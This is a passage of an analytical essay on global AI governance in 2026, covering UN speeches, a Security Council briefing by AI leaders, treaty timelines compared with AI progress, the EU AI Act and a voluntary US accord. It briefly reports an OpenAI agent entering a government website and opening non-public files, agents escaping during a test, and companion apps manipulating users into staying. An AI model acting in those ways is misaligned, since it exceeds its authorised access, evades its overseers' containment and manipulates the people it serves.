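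Guterres used his last address to the General Assembly as Secretary-General, on 22 September, to ask governments to "work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework, supported by credible and independent oversight" (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). He wanted the countries that lead in AI to share information about new dangers, cooperate on testing and agree on common safeguards. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reports that he compared the task to managing nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rivals who distrusted each other still found ways to avoid misunderstandings.

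The same day, Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and that his government would "encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). He objected to anyone but his own government supervising American companies. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he said that the government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice.

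Most other leaders who raised the subject wanted more control, though for different reasons. Emmanuel Macron of France wanted governments to be able to audit AI models themselves instead of depending on "a handful of private actors", but he also said France meant to compete in building them. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil accused technology companies of bypassing the UN. In total, 128 of the debate's 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

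On 23 September, France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of advanced AI, following more general discussions of AI since 2023. The Council heard from Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and opened non-public files.

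*OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports three suggestions from Amodei. He asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for better ways to evaluate AI models, and for common global standards for testing whether people could misuse a model or lose control of it. He said that Anthropic would slow down as much as it had to, but that no company could manage these risks alone.

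Altman called for standards on AI's capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting. He said AI could not be democratic if "labs in San Francisco alone" made the biggest decisions about it (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). This is nearly the same as Gordon-Levitt's view that digital technology should be "governed by people and for people".

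The two men risked little by asking for this, because the Council could not regulate their companies unless their own government let it. Their support for binding laws at home is better evidence of what they want, and that record is mixed. In the midterms, Anthropic spent money to support stricter rules, while OpenAI's president spent money to support lighter ones. Common standards could also benefit the largest companies, which can afford the testing more easily than newcomers can.

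In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio went much further than either of them. He wanted governments to license the most advanced AI, as they do with medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to release, report every security incident, and carry liability insurance. He rejected the companies' complaint that competition keeps them from slowing down, and said that they can.

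Insurance is the most unusual of these demands. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the company and charge it more if it is reckless, so some checking would happen even where officials lacked the expertise to do it. But no insurer could cover the worst outcomes that Bengio fears, and insurers have few past losses on which to base their prices.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company broken into in July, was the least alarmed. He said the biggest risk was the gap between those who have powerful AI and those who don't. Like Gordon-Levitt, he criticised "sci-fi imagery" for frightening the public. His company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself because comparable American models came with more restrictions. This is a problem for anyone drafting safety rules, because restrictions that stop attackers can also stop the people defending against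 them.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any global regulator. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, and he said that bodies like it should help countries share good practice and build their own expertise. The companies' pleas had not changed his position, as he had already said in February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the US government's plan for international standards is to get other countries to adopt American technology, and American standards along with it.

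Kratsios is right that a regulator needs to understand what it regulates, and few governments have the staff to examine an advanced model. But that is an equally strong argument against leaving each country to manage alone. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, has cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

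China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also warned against major powers that seek "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models, which is China's approach (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). Regulation and emergency response are hard to combine with open-source models, because a regulator can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

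The Council met for a briefing, which required no vote. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

The United States and China made more progress with each other. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House four days later, and the Center on International Cooperation describes the outcome as a narrow deal on AI incidents. Washington and Moscow set a precedent in June 1963, when they agreed to set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline or notification system doesn't restrict what companies may build, but rivals can agree on one quickly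 because neither side gives anything up.

### A framework within a year

Guterres took his proposal to a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. He asked governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), a much shorter time than Gordon-Levitt's seven years. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not do all this alone.

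A one-year timeline is plausible only because the framework would not be binding. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said before the summit, describing it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). Guterres will not oversee its completion because he leaves office at the end of December.

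Some governments are calling for controls without waiting for everyone to agree. By the time of the summit, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced models. Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a similar call from Paris.

### How long agreements take

Gordon-Levitt's figure of seven years sounds like a guess, but a reasonable one for a binding treaty. The table shows how long four agreements took to go from the first serious proposal to legal effect.

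| Agreement | First serious proposal | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish draft resolution at the UN, October 1958 | March 1970 | About 11 years |
| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Nordic plan for cuts, April 1983 | January 1989 | Just under 6 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Soviet draft treaty, March 1972 | April 1997 | 25 years |
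| Council of Europe's AI convention | Committee set up to study a treaty, September 2019 | Not by January 2026 | More than 6 years |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took a little over eight years, counting from 1961, when the General Assembly unanimously backed Ireland's proposal.

The chemical weapons talks dragged on largely because of inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted until 1987. Governments would have the same dispute over AI, and in some respects it would be harder to settle. An inspector can measure the chemicals in a tank, but a company can copy a model onto a few disks, and nobody can yet tell for certain from a model's weights what it will do. Data centres are easier to check because the largest use as much electricity as a city and they need specialised chips that only a few firms can make. Inspectors could at least find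 out who was able to train an advanced model.

The ozone talks went faster because a small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and the biggest of them, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The United States, where DuPont was based, also pushed for strict limits. Advanced AI also comes from a few companies, whose leaders say they want common rules. But nobody has a safe substitute to sell, and the American government opposes such rules.

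A treaty can also take effect without the countries that matter most. China and France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never have. The treaty probably still slowed their spread, since far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than many people expected in the 1960s. An AI treaty without the United States would do less, because most of the leading developers are American.

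The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, wrote the only AI treaty on the list. It needs five ratifications to take effect. The United States helped negotiate the treaty and signed it in September 2024, but signing a treaty without ratifying it does not make it binding. The treaty mainly covers governments' own use of AI. Each member can decide how to deal with private companies, and national security is exempt. The treaty is a precedent but also a warning, because its negotiators made it easier to accept by asking less of companies.

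### Would the rules still fit?

AI changes a great deal in much less than seven years. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that people could solve all of the puzzles, while the leading AI models scored less than 1 per cent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected these results in two posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

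That took eight months, and seven years is more than ten times as long. One set of puzzles is a narrow measure, and the models remain much less reliable at open-ended work. But if negotiators in March had written a treaty with strict controls for any model that scored above 50 per cent, they would have thought they were regulating a distant future system, and the controls would have covered products on sale before Christmas.

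The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended mostly on what people used AI for, such as hiring or policing. ChatGPT came out 19 months later and had so many uses that legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models while they were still negotiating. The Act took effect in August 2024, but the Commission could not fine the makers of those models until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. The EU has a parliament, a court and long practice at making common rules, so seven years for the whole world looks optimistic.

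Negotiators can, however, write a treaty that is designed to change. The Montreal Protocol originally required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. It also lets a two-thirds majority of its members, subject to some conditions, speed up the cuts for everyone without a new round of ratifications. Members first did this in 1990, 18 months after the Protocol took effect, and replaced the halving with a complete phase-out. An AI treaty could likewise set lasting duties, such as testing a model before release and reporting accidents, and leave the tests to a technical body that would revise them every few months. Governments may be reluctant to give such a body much freedom, because they would be agreeing to rules they had not yet seen.

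A simple calculation gives some support to Gordon-Levitt's argument for starting now. Suppose the chance of a major AI disaster is 5 per cent a year until an agreement takes effect. If an agreement takes seven years, the chance of at least one disaster before then is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. If governments waited two years before starting, it would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, but with any constant yearly risk, a late agreement would still be worth having, although further delay would reduce its value.

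An agreement in 2033 can't be the whole plan, because most of the risk in this example comes before it. Amodei told the Security Council that AI might be a year or two from matching what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. If he is right, governments will face the most dangerous period with whatever rules they already have. Starting talks would do harm if governments used them as an excuse to delay their own laws.

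### The rules that exist now

The main national arrangement in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, a week after Trump's UN speech, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* says the accord focuses mainly on self-regulation. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

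The companies are thus supposed to hire their auditors a month before those standards exist. An auditor can still check whether a company does what it claims, which would be better than taking its word. But the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, and the accord creates no new penalty for a company that withdraws. The accord did take far less time to reach than any treaty, and it covers most of the leading American developers. Some states go further. California, for instance, can fine a large developer that fails to publish a safety plan or report a serious incident.

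The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on these companies. It applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act sets stricter rules for the most powerful models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is one of them. Their makers must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

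The Commission can now demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the voluntary code of practice that the Commission offers as a way to comply, but it still has to obey the Act.

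The law also deals with part of Gordon-Levitt's complaint about chatbots. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Companies risk a fine of up to 7 per cent of turnover for breaking the ban. A companion app that sends pleading messages to stop users leaving is manipulative, but a regulator would struggle to show that an extra minute of chat amounts to significant harm.

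The Act has other gaps. It does not apply to military uses. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers agents that escape during a test, as OpenAI's did in July. In 2026, EU legislators also agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August of that year to December 2027 at the earliest.

China has binding rules of its own on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. Companies that ignore a UN recommendation will usually obey binding rules like these if they would otherwise lose customers or pay a large fine. Two speakers in Bridgetown wanted to use that power to make companies comply. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris call before entering a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted her government to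 be able to cut off an AI model in an emergency, and said "it has to be a condition of the sale".

An American AI company could easily do without customers in Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but it would find it harder to do without the EU and the other countries that signed the Norwegian and Finnish call if they all set the same conditions. The UN's framework could give them a common text, which they could copy into their laws without US permission.
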